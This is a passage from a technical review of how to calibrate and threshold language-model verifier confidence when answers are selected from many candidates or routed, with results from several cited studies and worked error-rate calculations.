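The correction changes which advertisements pass later stages, so Somani and colleagues recommend refitting it periodically. The same problem would arise if a language model system used its corrected confidence to choose answers or routes.

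### Verifiers that read all the candidates

Developers can build a verifier that scores each candidate based on all the candidates, instead of correcting the score after selection. Picking the highest score then doesn't make it miscalibrated, provided that the scores are calibrated given the verifier's full input.

Kim and colleagues' verifier reads the answering model's internal state at the tokens of each candidate's final answer. A small network combines these states across all candidates, within each candidate, and among candidates with equivalent answers. The network also receives the share of candidates that gave each answer, and it averages the log-odds of equivalent answers so that they get the same confidence. Kim and colleagues trained it to predict whether each answer was right, using 64 responses to each of 224 problems.

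The table shows the accuracy of the answer chosen from 64 candidates generated by a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model. The best alternative is the most accurate of the verifiers that score one candidate at a time, with or without weighted voting. The last column gives the ECE of the new verifier's confidence in the answers it chose.

| Problems | Majority vote | Best alternative | All candidates together | ECE after selection |
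|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 0.732 | 0.750 | 0.761 | 0.132 |
| OlympiadBench | 0.484 | 0.522 | 0.537 | 0.080 |
| AMC12 | 0.440 | 0.552 | 0.587 | 0.173 |
| AIME | 0.359 | 0.490 | 0.510 | 0.075 |
| Omni-MATH | 0.279 | 0.339 | 0.354 | 0.130 |

Kim and colleagues report that the chosen answers were better calibrated than answers chosen by verifiers that read one candidate at a time, whatever the number of candidates. Their method's ECE was still far from zero, at 0.075 to 0.173, possibly because the training problems came from a different collection. Further calibration on selected answers might therefore help.

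The accuracy gains became clear only with 16 or more candidates. With four, the verifier was slightly less accurate than the best alternative on all five sets.

The verifier does not depend heavily on grouping equivalent answers correctly. When Kim and colleagues replaced the equivalence check with a coin flip, a version of the verifier without the averaging step fell from 0.348 to 0.336 on Omni-MATH, while weighted voting fell from 0.321 to 0.246. The verifier takes 0.006 seconds to judge 16 candidates, compared with about 130 seconds for a language model that compares them in writing. But it needs the answering model's internal state, which commercial services usually don't provide, while policy-aware calibration needs only the scores.

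### Thresholds that promise a maximum error rate

Some applications need a limit on errors, for example that at most 5% of accepted answers are wrong. To set a threshold that meets this limit, developers label a sample of answers, count the errors above a proposed threshold and calculate how high the true error rate could plausibly be. If m accepted answers contain no errors, the 95% upper limit on the error rate is

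1 − 0.05^(1/m),

which first falls below 5% at m = 59. With one error, it takes 93 accepted answers.

The limit holds only if the system produces new answers in the same way as the labelled ones. Zhuang and colleagues set thresholds for a 5% error rate and applied them to best-of-16 answers from 67 pairs of an answering model and a verifier. Thresholds based on single answers let through too many errors in 44 pairs, while thresholds based on selected answers did so in none. In a test of three of their verifiers on unseen datasets with 32 candidates, 7.6–10.1% of accepted answers were wrong with single-answer thresholds and 3.5–4.3% with selected-answer thresholds.

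A system with routing can have an acceptable overall error rate even when one route has a high error rate. Suppose a system accepts 900 direct answers, of which 27 are wrong, and 100 answers after reasoning, of which 23 are wrong. The error rate is 5% overall but 23% after reasoning. Zhuang and colleagues found a similar problem with the 4-billion-parameter AutoThink on hard decisions in Chinese. Ordinary thresholds with a 5% target led to error rates of 27–28% among accepted answers on the reasoning route. Separate thresholds kept the system's error rate at 4.6%, but only by accepting no answers from that route. *Compositional Conformal Risk Control for Multi-Stage LLM Cascades* (2026) also notes that a routing rule alone provides no statistical check on each stage's errors.

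### Errors among accepted answers or among all questions

A promise of "at most 5% errors" can refer to a share of all questions or a share of accepted answers. If a system receives 1,000 questions, accepts 200 answers and gets 50 of those wrong, the accepted errors make up 5% of all questions but 25% of accepted answers.

*RouteNLP* (2026) describes a cascade whose developers set each threshold using 500 labelled examples per task and model. The thresholds are meant to ensure that at most 5% of all questions get an answer that is both accepted and inadequate. *Pause and Reflect* (2026) uses a similar limit for majority votes and notes that a system that always abstains would satisfy it. Someone deciding whether to trust an accepted answer instead needs a limit on the share of accepted answers that are inadequate.

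*LEC* (2025) provides the second kind. For an error limit α, its condition is that the average of

A × (W − α)

must not exceed zero, where A is 1 if the system accepts the answer and W is 1 if the answer is wrong. With α = 0.05, each accepted error adds 0.95 and each accepted right answer subtracts 0.05, so one error requires at least 19 right answers. In the example, the sum is 50 × 0.95 − 150 × 0.05 = 40, far above zero. The paper argues that methods based on upper confidence limits are often too cautious because they guard against unlucky calibration samples. Controlling the average instead lets the system accept more answers, but gives less protection against a single unlucky sample.

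These are conformal or closely related methods, which derive guarantees from labelled examples without assuming a particular distribution of scores. They do assume exchangeability, meaning that swapping calibration cases with new cases would not change their statistical properties. A single answer is not exchangeable with the best of 16, so the calibration examples must go through the same selection as new answers. *BOKBO (Best of K Bad Options)* (2026) makes a similar point about robots that choose among several sampled actions and then decide whether to act.

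### How many labels a useful threshold needs

A confidence threshold can be valid and still accept almost no answers. Balaji tested thresholds on two open models' solutions to grade-school mathematics problems, using 74 labelled problems for one model and 122 for the other. The error targets were 16% and 10%, close to the models' ordinary error rates. Thresholds set on best-of-32 answers were valid, but in three of the four main combinations of model and score, they accepted at most 0.5% of answers on average. In the fourth, the accepted share rose from 9% with single answers to 22% with best-of-32 answers, because selection had lowered that model's error rate to 12%.

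The small samples explain much of this. Balaji's standard procedure considers up to 20 thresholds and divides a 10% allowance for failure among them. For an error target of 10%, it needs at least

ln(20 / 0.10) / −ln(0.90) = 50.3,

or 51 accepted labelled answers without a single error. If 5% of the accepted answers are wrong, it needs about 195, more than either model had in total.

A procedure's guarantee also means less when it rarely accepts any answers, because accepting nothing counts as a success. A procedure allowed to fail 10% of the time that finds a usable threshold only 10% of the time could be wrong whenever it finds one. In one simulated case, Balaji's standard procedure found a threshold in 0.4% of trials, and 69% of those thresholds gave error rates above the target, though usually only slightly. Zhuang and colleagues' 67 pairs exclude any where the system accepted no answers,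 so their result does not show how often that happens.

Fixing the order of the thresholds in advance avoids dividing the allowance, provided the first one already accepts enough answers. For single answers and a target of three quarters of the ordinary error rate, this raised the average share of answers accepted from 5% to 16%. More labels also help, but how much depends on how well the score separates correct answers from incorrect ones. In simulations with an error rate of 16% and a target of 12%, a score with an AUROC of 0.76 required about 200 labelled problems to produce a threshold in most trials, and about 500 to accept half of the answers. With an AUROC of 0.66, even 3,000 were not enough to accept half.

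These numbers apply only to the task that supplied the labels. When Balaji used thresholds from the mathematics problems on other tasks, errors exceeded the target in 40 of 45 cases where the new task was harder than the target allowed, and in none of the 27 where it was easier.

Developers who use the same labelled questions to choose a system and to estimate its error rate introduce another selection effect. *Anytime-Valid PAC-Bayes Certificates for Adaptive Test-Time Scaling* (2026) compares 25 ways of sampling and combining answers from GPT-4.1-mini on grade-school mathematics. For the set-up that looked best, a nominal 95% upper limit on the error rate was below the rate on held-out questions in 22.5% of trials. Chance variation in the held-out questions may account for some of these misses. Developers can avoid the selection effect by estimating the chosen system's error rate on new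 labelled questions, or by using a limit that holds for all the set-ups at once, such as the one the paper derives.
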